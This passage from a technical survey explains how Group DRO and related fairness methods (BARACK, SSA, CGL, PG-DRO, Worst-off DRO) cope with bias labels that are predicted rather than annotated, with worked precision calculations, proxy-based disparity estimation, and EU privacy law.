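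The theorem's bounds are too loose to rank BARACK correctly against Group DRO trained on the labelled images alone. With $m$ labelled images, the bound on excess loss scales as $1/(q\sqrt{m})$ for BARACK and as $1/\sqrt{qm}$ for Group DRO. For CelebA, where $q$ is 0.85%, BARACK's bound is about eleven times as large, ignoring constants, but BARACK did better than Group DRO in every experiment.

Corollary 3 reaches a milder conclusion by assuming more. It supposes that, among images from the same true group, the predictor's answer has no connection with how hard the final classifier finds the image. Sohoni and colleagues show that the average loss on a predicted group is then a blend:

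$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid \text{predicted group } g]=(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid \text{true group } g]+a\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$$

The number $a$ is the fraction of images in the predicted group that lie outside the true group, divided by the same fraction for the whole dataset. For a rare group, the divisor is close to one, so $a$ nearly equals the first fraction. If $a$ is zero, Group DRO trains on the true groups. If $a$ is one, every predicted group resembles the whole dataset, and minimising the worst group's loss is the same as minimising the average loss. Unrelated errors pull the method towards ordinary training, and the corollary guarantees a worst-group loss no higher than that of ordinary training, apart from sampling error.

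The assumption is very strong, as the paper acknowledges. The derivation also treats the examples wrongly placed in a group as a representative sample of everyone outside it. This fails on CelebA because hair colour is known, so anyone wrongly placed among the predicted blond men is a blond woman. The loss on that predicted group is therefore a blend of the losses on blond men and blond women, which matters for the example below.

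### Real errors against random ones

Sohoni and colleagues tested whether the predictor's mistakes behave like random ones. They randomly flipped true group labels until the number of confusions between each pair of groups matched BARACK's, then ran Group DRO on these labels with the same settings. If the real predictor tended to fail on images that were also hard for the final classifier, BARACK should do worse than the random version.

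BARACK and the random version performed similarly in most settings, so BARACK's prediction errors did about as much harm as random ones would. BARACK was often slightly ahead, perhaps because the hyperparameters had been tuned for it and not for the random labels. On U-MNIST, however, it fell behind the random version when few labelled images were available, and the gap shrank as the number of labelled images grew. A likely cause is that an eight written too badly for the predictor to recognise is also hard to classify as five or above. The predicted group that Group DRO tries to protect would then lose these eights and keep the easier ones.

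### Half of the predicted blond men are women

The recall figures for SSA help show how many misassigned examples Group DRO can tolerate. Nam and colleagues report recall but not precision, which can be calculated from the recalls and the group sizes. The CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women.

With 10% of the validation labels and group-wise thresholds, the predictor recognises 83.6% of the blond men, or about 1,160. It also recognises 95.1% of the blond women, and the remaining 4.9% amount to about 1,120 people. The predicted group of blond men then has about 2,280 members, and only 51% of them are men. The same calculation for the other versions of the predictor gives:

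| Labelled data | Predictor training | Blond men found | Blond women added by mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of validation set | Labelled images only | 976 | 686 | 59% |
| | One threshold | 1,060 | 275 | 79% |
| | Group-wise thresholds | 1,160 | 1,121 | 51% |
| 5% of validation set | Labelled images only | 953 | 847 | 53% |
| | One threshold | 940 | 366 | 72% |
| | Group-wise thresholds | 1,050 | 1,670 | 39% |

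The group-wise thresholds find about 100 more blond men than a single threshold, but they also include roughly 850 to 1,300 more women, which lowers their precision. Yet the final classifier trained on the 51% group reached 90.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.5% for Group DRO with true labels. The one trained on the 39% group reached 86.7%.

BARACK's theorem cannot explain this. The predictor's error rate on blond men is 16.4%, and they make up 0.85% of the data, so $r/q$ is about 19. The proof caps the relevant quantity at one, where the bound allows any loss up to the maximum. To get below the cap, a predictor would need an error rate under about 0.85% in every group, so 99% accuracy in every group would not be enough.

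Group DRO tolerates the blond women wrongly included in the predicted group of blond men because most of them are easy to classify. Suppose that partway through training, the average loss is 1.0 on blond men and 0.1 on blond women. The predicted group's loss is then about 0.56, still far above that of the other groups, so its weight keeps rising. Within the group, the women already classified as blond have small losses and hardly change the model, so most of the learning signal comes from the men.

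The problem appears near the end of training. Suppose the other groups settle at a loss of 0.2 and blond women at 0.1. The mixed group reaches 0.2 when the blond men's loss is still about 0.3, and from then on Group DRO no longer gives it extra weight. A second, smaller problem comes from the correction for group size, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Sohoni and colleagues set $C$ to 3 on CelebA, so the correction would be 0.081 for the true group of 1,387 and 0.063 for the predicted one.

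Some of the errors may even help. If the predictor mislabels a blond woman as a man, a classifier that relies on gender would probably also treat her as a man and tend to classify her as "not blond", so giving her extra weight counters that shortcut. The shortcut probably classifies a blond man correctly if the predictor mislabels him as a woman, so failing to give him extra weight does little harm.

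### Errors that would do real damage

The worst errors put images whose loss stays high into a small group. A wrong target label does this more easily than a wrong bias label. If the dataset mislabelled 1% of its 66,874 non-blond men as blond, 669 of them would join the 1,387 men who really are blond. Group DRO would then keep raising the group's weight and training the model on the wrong labels, as probably happened in the POTER experiments with wrong target labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) describes a related failure in methods that give extra weight to any high-loss image without using groups, which leads the model to memorise mislabelled images. It proposes restricting the method to groups that a simple feature can separate, since randomly mislabelled images share no such feature.

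A method can also limit the damage from wrong labels by checking training images against a small clean set. Qiao and colleagues tested their method, GSR, by flipping up to 40% of the target labels in the images it uses to refit the last layer, while leaving the small set with bias labels intact. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave almost every mislabelled image from the rare groups a weight near zero. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* adds a harsher test that corrupts up to 60% of the target labels in the rare groups and none in the others. Both tests corrupt target labels, so they measure the harm from hard intruders and not the quality of a bias predictor.

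Missed group members do harm if they differ from the ones the predictor finds. In the SSA example, about 230 blond men are grouped with some 22,000 predicted blond women. If the classifier gave each of these men only a 5% chance of being blond, their losses of about 3.0 would raise that group's average by 0.03, which would barely affect Group DRO. The classifier can still learn to recognize the missed men from the 1,160 blond men the predictor found, as long as the two sets are similar, which they would not be if, say, the predictor missed every man with short hair.

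In the extreme case, a predictor infers the bias attribute from the target label. A predictor that labelled every blond person a woman and made no other mistakes would be right on 99.1% of the CelebA training set, but it would leave the group of blond men empty, so group DRO could not protect them. BARACK's use of the target label carries a mild form of this risk. If the labelled portraits came in their natural proportions, the log-probabilities would favour "woman" for a blond person by odds of about 16 to 1, and the predictor would label doubtful cases as women. Labelling equal numbers of portraits from each group removes this skew.

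### Methods with fixed weights are less forgiving

BARACK tested random errors with Group DRO, which keeps adjusting its weights as the losses change. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) studied random errors in methods that set the weights once, from the group sizes. It examined refitting a network's last layer with either reweighting or downsampling, which discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest.

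Their analysis assumes two target labels, two values of the bias attribute and two equally rare groups, each with a share $\pi$ of the data. If every bias label flips with probability $p$, the apparent share of each rare group becomes

$$\pi^{(p)}=(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)$$

because a fraction $p$ of each large group now counts as rare. Take the rare groups at 2% each, as in the authors' numerical example, and flip 5% of the labels. The apparent share is 4.3%, and only 44% of the images in it belong there. Downsampling to equal apparent sizes should make each rare group a quarter of the data. By the formula that Stromberg and colleagues derive, it brings each one to only 11%.

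They prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data, reweighting and downsampling reach the same worst-group accuracy, and that this accuracy falls smoothly to the level of ordinary training as $p$ approaches 50%. The result at 50% agrees with Corollary 3, but the decline starts at small values of $p$. In their experiments on several public datasets, once 5% of the training labels were wrong, a method that uses no bias labels outperformed the leading methods that use them.

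A precision of 44% is close to SSA's precision for blond men, and those errors did Group DRO no visible harm. The outcomes probably differ because Group DRO raises a group's weight until its loss comes down, while a fixed weight stays too small if wrongly included examples make the group look larger than it is. This is a conjecture, because the two results come from different models and datasets, and neither paper compares both types of method on the same corrupted labels.

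Stromberg and colleagues point out that human labels also contain errors, citing work that found error rates of up to 40% in image labels, and they expect similar rates for bias attributes. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent. Some of the predictor's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the reference labels, and Group DRO "with true labels" already trains on some noisy labels.

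### Several correction methods with estimated labels

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender (2026) ran four correction methods twice, once with true bias labels and once with estimated ones. They estimated the labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) rather than a trained predictor. SpRAy computes a heat map for each image showing what influenced the classifier's decision, then groups similar maps. A person inspects the groups and decides which ones reflect reliance on the misleading cue.

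The study deliberately made the task hard. Each dataset has 800 training and 200 validation images, except Follicles, a medical dataset with 1,507 images. Both classes are tied to the cue in 98% of cases in the symmetric versions, but only one class is in the asymmetric versions. In both versions, each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. The correction methods start from a small network that has already learned the bias.

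SpRAy worked well only on Squares, a synthetic dataset in which the cue is the brightness of the background. It produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including both versions with hair colour as the target and gender as the cue. In those two versions, it tended to sort the portraits by background colour. On the remaining versions, its precision varied by group. In CelebA Smiling, where the cue is the opacity of a watermark, only six of the 30 images in one predicted rare group belonged there.

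Two of the four methods are Group DRO, applied here to the already biased network, and DFR, which refits the last layer on a group-balanced set. The other two use bias labels to find the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, which Delzer and Bender used to choose their models. Results with true labels come first, followed by those with SpRAy labels.

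| Dataset | Lowest precision in any group | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 51.1% | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 68.1% | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 51.3% | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
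| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 75.4% | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 63.4% | 72.5% | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Averaged over the five rows, DFR lost 3.9 points with estimated labels, RR-ClArC 3.4, P-ClArC 3.2 and Group DRO 0.8. This ranking does not deserve much weight. P-ClArC loses nine points on asymmetric Squares even though the SpRAy labels there are almost perfect, so changes of that size can arise without label errors. Group DRO's average is small partly because large changes offset each other. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8% on CelebA Smiling, where the labels were least accurate, and fell from 75.6% to 38.6% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the cue is the hospital's colour cast.

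The Follicles row is the most informative because its smallest group has 93 training images instead of eight. On this dataset, Group DRO's gain over the biased network fell from 6.7 points with true labels to 1.0 with estimated labels, and DFR's fell from 10.2 to 3.6.

Delzer and Bender also found that label errors affected the choice of the final model, which BARACK's theorem does not cover. On CelebA Smiling, they examined the twenty RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores under SpRAy labels. One of them, though trained on noisy labels, would have performed about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels. But the mislabelled validation images gave the top score to a different model, which reached only 57.0%. SSA and BARACK avoid this problem because they choose the final model using images whose bias labels come from people.

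The SpRAy results therefore apply only partly to trained bias predictors. The mechanism should be the same wherever estimated labels feed Group DRO or DFR, and estimated validation labels are a risk whatever their source. The size of the losses is a poor guide to what trained predictors would cause, because the rare groups had eight images, so each mislabelled image had a large effect. Label quality also differs, because SpRAy can detect only the features the biased classifier used. It could not separate men from women in CelebA, which a predictor trained on a few gender labels does well.

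## Handling uncertain predictions: random labels and probabilities

SSA and BARACK give each training image a single predicted bias label, even when the prediction is uncertain. Two later methods account for this uncertainty. CGL gives images with uncertain predictions a random label, and PG-DRO divides each image between groups according to the predicted probabilities.

### CGL and its fairness measure

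In *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) use a dataset where every image has a target label but only some have a bias label. Their method, confidence-based group label assignment (CGL), fills in the missing bias labels and passes the completed dataset to an existing fairness method.

The fairness methods have a slightly different goal from Group DRO. Among images with the same target label, they try to make the classifier equally accurate for every value of the bias attribute. The gap for a target label $y$ is

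$$\Delta_y=\max_{a,a'}\Big|P\big(f(x)=y\mid a,y\big)-P\big(f(x)=y\mid a',y\big)\Big|$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $a$ and $a'$ are two values of the bias attribute. If a classifier that estimates age recognises 90% of the over-40s in one ethnic group, 60% in another, and something in between for the rest, the gap for that age class is 30 points. Jung and colleagues report the largest gap over all target labels and also the average.

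A classifier that puts every face in the same age class is useless, but it scores perfectly on this measure because all its gaps are zero. Jung and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest gap only among models that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model.

CGL trains its predictor on 80% of the images with bias labels and uses the other 20% to choose a confidence threshold, $\tau$. It picks the $\tau$ that maximizes the number of held-out images on which the predictor is either right with confidence above $\tau$ or wrong with confidence at or below $\tau$.

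The predictor then labels the remaining images. If its highest probability for an image exceeds $\tau$, the image gets the predicted value. Otherwise CGL draws a value at random, in the proportions found among labelled images with the same target label. If 40% of the labelled over-40s are White, a doubtful face in that age class has a 40% chance of the label "White". A threshold of zero keeps every prediction, and a threshold of one makes every missing label random. (One figure caption in the paper has these two extremes the wrong way round.)

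In effect, this rule keeps predictions at confidence levels where the predictor is right more than half the time. With four ethnic groups, the best guess can easily be right less than half the time. With only two values, a predictor with accurate probabilities would be right at least half the time, so CGL would keep all its predictions. It would assign random labels only if the predictor were overconfident or the held-out sample were noisy.

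### Why a random label cancels out

Suppose an age class contains 700 images with one value of the bias attribute and 300 with the other. Each image counts for 1/700 of the accuracy in the first group or 1/300 in the second. An image with an uncertain prediction gets a random label, with a 70% chance of joining the first group and a 30% chance of joining the second. On average, it contributes 0.7/700 = 0.001 to the first group's accuracy and 0.3/300 = 0.001 to the second's. Whether the classifier gets the image right or wrong, both accuracies change by the same amount on average, so the gap between them stays the same.

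Jung and colleagues prove this for any number of attribute values. By Bayes' rule, the weight of image $x$ in the accuracy of the group $(a,y)$ is

$$P(x\mid a,y)=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(x\mid y)}{P(a\mid y)}$$

Drawing an image's bias label from the label proportions within its class sets $P(a\mid x,y)$ equal to $P(a\mid y)$. These terms cancel in Bayes' rule for $P(x\mid a,y)$, leaving $P(x\mid y)$, which is the same for every $a$. The image therefore has no effect on the fairness constraint, though the ordinary loss still uses its target label. Drawing each label value with equal probability would not have this effect, because the image would weigh more in the smaller group. In practice the cancellation is approximate, since each image gets only one draw and the training methods use smoother substitutes for the fairness gap.

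A second result compares the random label with the predictor's best guess. If two attribute values are equally common in a class and an image has a 60% chance of having the first, its true influence on the gap is proportional to $0.6/0.5-0.4/0.5=0.4$. A random label makes the influence zero, which is much closer than the best guess's $1/0.5=2$. At 90% confidence the true influence is 1.6, and the best guess is closer than the random label. At 75% they are equally far off.

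This argument assumes that the predictor's probabilities are correct, and it covers single images, not the gap as a whole. CGL's threshold rule does not use the 75% figure. Weighting the image by 0.6 and 0.4 is a third option, and by the same arithmetic it gives exactly the right influence.

### Results with a tenth of the labels

UTKFace contains face photographs labelled with age and ethnicity. In these experiments, the target is one of three age classes and the bias attribute is one of four ethnic groups. Jung and colleagues kept the ethnicity labels for 10% of the training images and combined CGL with three fairness methods. MFD penalises differences between the features the network computes for each ethnic group, FairHSIC penalises statistical dependence between features and bias labels, and LBC repeatedly reweights the images. The table shows the largest gap in percentage points, with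 the standard deviation over four runs.

| Treatment of images without a bias label | MFD | FairHSIC | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of training | 36.0 ± 2.9 | 42.0 ± 3.7 | 42.5 ± 7.1 |
| Random label for all | 37.3 ± 3.2 | 36.5 ± 2.6 | 40.8 ± 3.0 |
| Predictor's best guess for all | 35.8 ± 4.5 | 33.5 ± 1.7 | 36.5 ± 2.9 |
| CGL | 27.3 ± 2.8 | 32.5 ± 2.7 | 34.0 ± 1.9 |

Ordinary training had a gap of 39.0, so two of the three methods did worse than no correction when they used only the labelled tenth. CGL had the smallest gap in every column, but only its 8.5-point lead over the best-guess labels with MFD is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Its leads with FairHSIC and LBC are 1.0 and 2.5 points. With MFD, CGL also had the higher accuracy, 82.2% against 79.2%, and its gap was close to the 24.0 that MFD reached with every true label.

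CGL's replacement of doubtful guesses with random labels lowered the accuracy of the bias labels from 77.7% to 75.2%. The types of error therefore matter as well as the number. To test this, Jung and colleagues built an artificial predictor that was exactly as accurate as the real one but whose wrong answers were random ethnic groups. With MFD, its labels led to much smaller gaps than the real predictor's best guesses, and CGL's gaps were nearly as small.

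In BARACK's similar test, real errors did about as much harm as random ones. The two tests differ in the training method, the number of attribute values and the measure, any of which could explain the disagreement. The photographs on which the UTKFace predictor was least confident had unusual lighting, odd angles or poor quality, and may well be harder for the age classifier too.

Another option is to drop images with uncertain predictions, but this also discards their target labels. Jung and colleagues tried this with UPS, a semi-supervised method that filters out such predictions. UPS combined with LBC lost accuracy when bias labels were scarce, and CGL mostly beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

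Random labels matter less on CelebA, where the predictor only has to recognise gender. With MFD and 1% of the gender labels, the largest gap was 10.8 points for CGL and 11.4 for best-guess labels, with only two runs of each. CGL can also do worse than best-guess labels, as it did on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, when Jung and colleagues paired it with a method that trains against an adversary. With a quarter of the bias labels, the gap was 18.0 points for CGL and 14.0 for best-guess labels.

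### Adding 73,377 unlabelled faces

CGL can also use images from a dataset that lacks the bias label. Jung and colleagues trained the predictor on all 20,813 UTKFace training images and used it to label 73,377 faces from FairFace, a larger and more balanced collection. They withheld FairFace's own ethnicity labels.

| Training images | Method | Accuracy | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
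| UTKFace | Ordinary training | 80.3% | 39.0 | 20.2 |
| UTKFace | MFD with true labels | 83.5% | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| UTKFace and FairFace | Ordinary training | 81.2% | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| UTKFace and FairFace | MFD with CGL | 84.4% | 19.5 | 13.0 |

Most of the improvement in fairness came from the extra photographs. Ordinary training on the combined set cut the largest gap from 39.0 to 24.0 points, slightly below what MFD achieved with every true label on UTKFace alone. Adding MFD and the predicted labels cut the gap by another 4.5 points and raised accuracy by about three. The comparison has no run with best-guess labels for the FairFace images, so it does not isolate the effect of the random labels. A predictor may also lose accuracy on a new dataset, which Jung and colleagues list as a limitation of CGL.

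### PG-DRO: splitting an image between groups

PG-DRO replaces group membership with a probability. Ghosal and Li train a predictor on the labelled images alone, sampling the rarer ones more often, and keep its full output for each training image. The weight $w_{i,g}$ of image $i$ in group $g=(y_i,a)$ is the predicted probability of $a$, and the image has no weight in groups with a different target label. PG-DRO then minimises

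$$\max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i} w_{i,g}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i w_{i,g}$$

This is the Group DRO objective with size correction, except that the group size $\tilde n_g$ is a sum of probabilities. If every probability is zero or one, the two objectives are identical.

For example, one blond portrait might have a 51% chance of showing a man and a loss of 2.0, and another a 99% chance and a loss of 1.0. If each image gets its more likely label, both count as blond men, whose average loss is 1.5. With probabilities, the average for blond men is $(0.51\times2.0+0.99\times1.0)/1.50=1.34$, and the average for blond women is $(0.49\times2.0+0.01\times1.0)/0.50=1.98$. If the predictor's estimate for the first portrait falls from 51% to 49%, the portrait changes groups under the single-label method, and the average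 for blond men drops from 1.5 to 1.0. With probabilities, that average drops only from 1.34 to 1.33.

Ghosal and Li ran both Group DRO and PG-DRO on the output of the same two predictors, one trained only on labelled images and the other with SSA's method. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs where they reported them.

| Validation labels used | Predictor | Waterbirds, one label | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, one label | CelebA, probabilities |
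|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Labelled images only | 88.0% | 91.0 ± 0.6% | 88.6% | 90.0 ± 0.9% |
| 100% | SSA | 89.0 ± 0.6% | 91.0 ± 0.8% | 89.8 ± 1.3% | 89.8 ± 1.1% |
| 5% | Labelled images only | 87.5% | 89.2 ± 0.5% | 87.5% | 89.4 ± 1.0% |
| 5% | SSA | 87.1 ± 0.7% | 89.2 ± 0.6% | 86.7 ± 1.1% | 87.8 ± 1.0% |

On Waterbirds, using probabilities adds 1.7 to 3.0 points, well beyond the variation between runs. On CelebA, the gain ranges from 0 to 1.9 points, which is too close to that variation to show whether probabilities help. The simpler predictor did about as well as SSA's in these experiments, even with 5% of the labels.

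Hard labels might hurt on Waterbirds because errors in the largest group, landbirds on land, can outnumber the correctly identified members of a smaller one. With 5% of the labels, the simpler predictor got the background right for 89.4% of landbirds on land. It put the other 370 or so in the same group as the 173 landbirds on water that it correctly identified, so only about a third of that predicted group belonged there. Probabilities would reduce the weight of any misclassified landbird the predictor was unsure about, but not of those it got wrong with confidence.

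PG-DRO, using all the validation labels, also scored higher than Group DRO with true labels on all four standard datasets. Three of the leads are within or close to the spread: 91.0% against 90.7% on Waterbirds, 90.0% against 88.7% on CelebA and 78.9% against 77.5% on MultiNLI. The fourth, 73.6% against 69.1% on CivilComments, is larger than the spread of either method. More accurate labels cannot explain these leads, because Group DRO already used the true ones. Splitting examples between groups may also act as a kind of regularisation, but the experiments do not test that.

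Ghosal and Li illustrate the mechanism with 4,000 artificial points, 95% of which follow the misleading cue. Their predictor, trained on 100 labelled points, was unsure mainly about points in the rare groups. Hard labels put some of these in the wrong group at full weight, and the final classifier relied more on the misleading cue than when trained with probabilities.

### Worst-off DRO: no prediction at all

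Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, object to predicting missing labels for sensitive attributes because the predictions could be misused, misdescribe people, or reveal information that people chose to withhold. Their method, Worst-off DRO, needs only each group's share of the data, which it can estimate from the labelled images if labels are missing at random.

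At each step, Worst-off DRO searches the possible assignments of unlabelled images to groups for the one with the highest weighted loss, and the model trains to minimise that loss. Images with known labels stay in their groups, and the group sizes must match the estimated shares within a tolerance. The true assignment is very likely among the allowed assignments, so this loss is very likely an upper bound on the true Group DRO loss.

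High-loss images end up in small groups that already have a high weight. If such a group contains 1% of images, the search fills it with roughly the 1% that have the highest loss. On a strongly biased dataset, those include many of the bias-conflicting images, so the assignments probably still contain some information about the withheld attribute.

This caution lowers accuracy a lot. With labels for about a tenth of the Waterbirds training images, Worst-off DRO reached 65% accuracy on the smallest group, compared with 60% for ordinary training and 83% for Group DRO with every label. On CelebA, with 8,030 labelled portraits, the corresponding figures were 49%, 45% and 80%. Lokhande and colleagues chose settings by overall accuracy first, which lowers all these scores compared with those for SSA and PG-DRO. Even so, Worst-off DRO closed only about a fifth of the gap between ordinary training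 and Group DRO on Waterbirds, and a ninth on CelebA.

### Measuring a group from guesses about its members

Group DRO with predicted labels and PG-DRO both have to estimate a group's average loss without knowing who belongs to the group. Lenders and their regulators face the same statistical problem. In the United States, credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not require applicants to state it, so regulators have estimated race from surname and address. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), this technique supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, but later studies found that it tended to overstate disparities. The paper sets out to explain why.

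They compare two estimates of the gap in loan approval rates between two races. The thresholded estimate assigns each applicant to a race if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, and leaves out anyone below it. The weighted estimate keeps everybody and weights each decision by the probability:

$$\hat\mu(a)=\frac{\sum_i P(a\mid z_i)\,d_i}{\sum_i P(a\mid z_i)}$$

Here $d_i$ is one if applicant $i$ got the loan and zero otherwise, and $z_i$ is the information used to guess race, such as the address. PG-DRO computes a group's average loss in the same way, with the loss on an image in place of the loan decision.

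Chen and colleagues give two invented examples, each with 100 people in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. One race makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the other race makes up the rest. In the first example, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, the lender approves 70% of the advantaged race and 80% of the other race in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The table also includes the weighted estimate, calculated from the formula.

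| Example | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Disadvantaged race favoured within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |

The thresholded estimate treats all residents of the rich neighbourhood as the advantaged race. It therefore assigns approved members of the other race and rejected members of the advantaged race to the wrong race. These errors are correlated with the outcome, so they inflate the gap. The weighted estimate is exactly right in the first example but too high in the second, because members of the two races who share an address have different chances of approval, and this difference cannot be inferred from the address.

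Chen and colleagues show that, as the number of applicants grows, the error of the weighted estimate approaches

$$\hat\mu(a)-\mu(a)\;\longrightarrow\;-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=a\},\,D\mid Z)\big]}{P(A=a)}$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the true approval rate, $A$ is the applicant's race, $D$ is the decision and $Z$ is the information behind the guess. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same $Z$, members of race $a$ get more approvals. If race and outcome are unrelated once $Z$ is known, the covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is right. If one race does better than its neighbours, the estimate understates that race's approval rate.

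They tested both estimates on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race, using only the census tract as a proxy for race. The thresholded estimate overstated the approval gap between White and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted estimate understated it, because most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The thresholded estimate's error also depended heavily on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants excluded from 6.5% to 63%.

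Weighting is much easier with an image classifier. Its loss on an image depends only on the image and the target label, so if the bias predictor's probabilities are correct given both, the covariance is zero. Suppose ten equally ambiguous blond portraits each have a 10% chance of showing a man. Together they add one portrait's worth of weight to the blond men, and on average one of the ten is a man. The classifier's average loss is the same for him as for the nine women, because nothing that affects the loss distinguishes the men from the women in such portraits.

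The probabilities have to be correct, but networks are often overconfident. In the CGL experiments on UTKFace, over 65% of predictions had confidence above 0.9, although the predictor was wrong on 12% to 22% of images, depending on how many labels it had. PG-DRO also oversamples images from rare groups when training its predictor, which shifts the probabilities towards those groups. Small errors can matter a lot. Raising the predicted probability of being a man by 0.02 for each of the 22,880 blond women in CelebA would add the weight of about 460 images to the group of 1,387 blond men.

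### Weak predictors can be enough to measure a gap

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, ask how far a poor predictor can distort a measured gap, and whether the distortion can be undone. They consider a classifier with two possible answers and a bias attribute with two values. If the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's answers among people with the same true attribute, then

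$$\text{error}\;\le\;\delta\,\Big(P(A=1\mid\hat A=2)+P(A=2\mid\hat A=1)\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap, $A$ the true attribute and $\hat A$ the predicted one. The two probabilities are the shares of wrong members in each predicted set. In this case the measured gap is the true one multiplied by one minus their sum. If the true gap is 20 points and the shares are 20% and 30%, the measured gap is 10 points.

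Mistakes unrelated to the outcome therefore shrink the measured gap, for the same reason that they pull predicted groups towards the overall average in BARACK's analysis. In the lending example, the mistakes were related to the outcome and widened the gap. Zhu and colleagues found shrinkage on COMPAS with race guessed from names. Some models that appeared to have a gap of 0.02 had a true gap above 0.10, and the guesses made random forests look fairer than decision trees when they were less fair.

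If the error rates are known, the calculation can be reversed, so a measured gap of 10 points divided by 0.5 gives the true gap of 20. Zhu and colleagues estimate the rates without any true labels by comparing three predictors. Three yes-or-no predictors have eight possible combinations of outputs, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns, which are the attribute's share of the population and two error rates for each predictor. Two predictors would give only three equations for five unknowns.

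The method requires each predictor to be better than chance, and the predictors' mistakes to be independent of one another among people with the same true attribute. The second condition is harder to satisfy. For example, three face classifiers trained on similar photographs would probably fail on the same blurred pictures.

On COMPAS, the three name-based predictors averaged 68.9% accuracy. The raw estimate of the gap in how often a model predicts reoffending was off by 41% to 51% of the true value, depending on the model, and the better version of the correction was off by 11% to 31%. On CelebA, where the task was to detect a smile and gender was the attribute, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to a gender classifier until it was only 58.5% accurate. The raw estimate was then off by 78%, and two versions of the correction were off by 9% and 20%. But with an 82.4% accurate predictor,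 the raw error was only 7%, and one version of the correction raised it to 21%. The CelebA test also favours the correction, because the researchers added the noise at random and simulated two of the three predictors.

Corrected measurements can also guide training. On CelebA, training to equalise the raw measured gap left a true gap of 0.058 on test images, compared with 0.021 when training used the real gender labels. With the correction, the gap was between 0.015 and 0.045 for six feature extractors. The correction works because the fairness constraint depends only on group averages. Group DRO also requires choosing which individual images get extra weight, and the error rates do not identify them.

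Zhu and colleagues argue that weak predictors are preferable because they reveal less about each person. If a predictor gives the wrong gender 40% of the time at random, its output changes the odds that someone is a man by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Storing three such independent predictions, as the correction requires, would raise that maximum to about 3.4.

### Privacy and European law

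Predicting someone's ethnicity or gender creates a record that the dataset did not contain. In European data protection law, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, among other things, unless an exception applies. Gender is not on its list, though a gender label attached to an identifiable face is still personal data. The EU's AI Act originally included an exception for correcting bias, in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a new Article 4a. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the exception has covered providers and deployers of all AI systems and models since 27 July 2026, and lawmakers kept the requirement of strict necessity that the European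 Commission had wanted to relax. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions as follows: synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, technical limits restrict re-use, security is state of the art, and the data is deleted once the bias has been corrected. The methods described here can easily meet the deletion condition because they need the predicted labels only during training. Strict necessity may be harder to show for a developer who could have used a method like Worst-off DRO, which makes no predictions about individuals but loses much of the accuracy.

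## Training the predictor on another dataset: FLAC

SSA, BARACK, CGL and PG-DRO need bias labels for some images in the dataset they debias. FLAC, by Sarridis and colleagues, needs none in that dataset, as long as another dataset records the attribute. It compares the predictor's internal features for pairs of images to determine whether they share the attribute, rather than assigning each image to a group. It then adjusts the main model's features for selected pairs.

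### How well the predictors transfer

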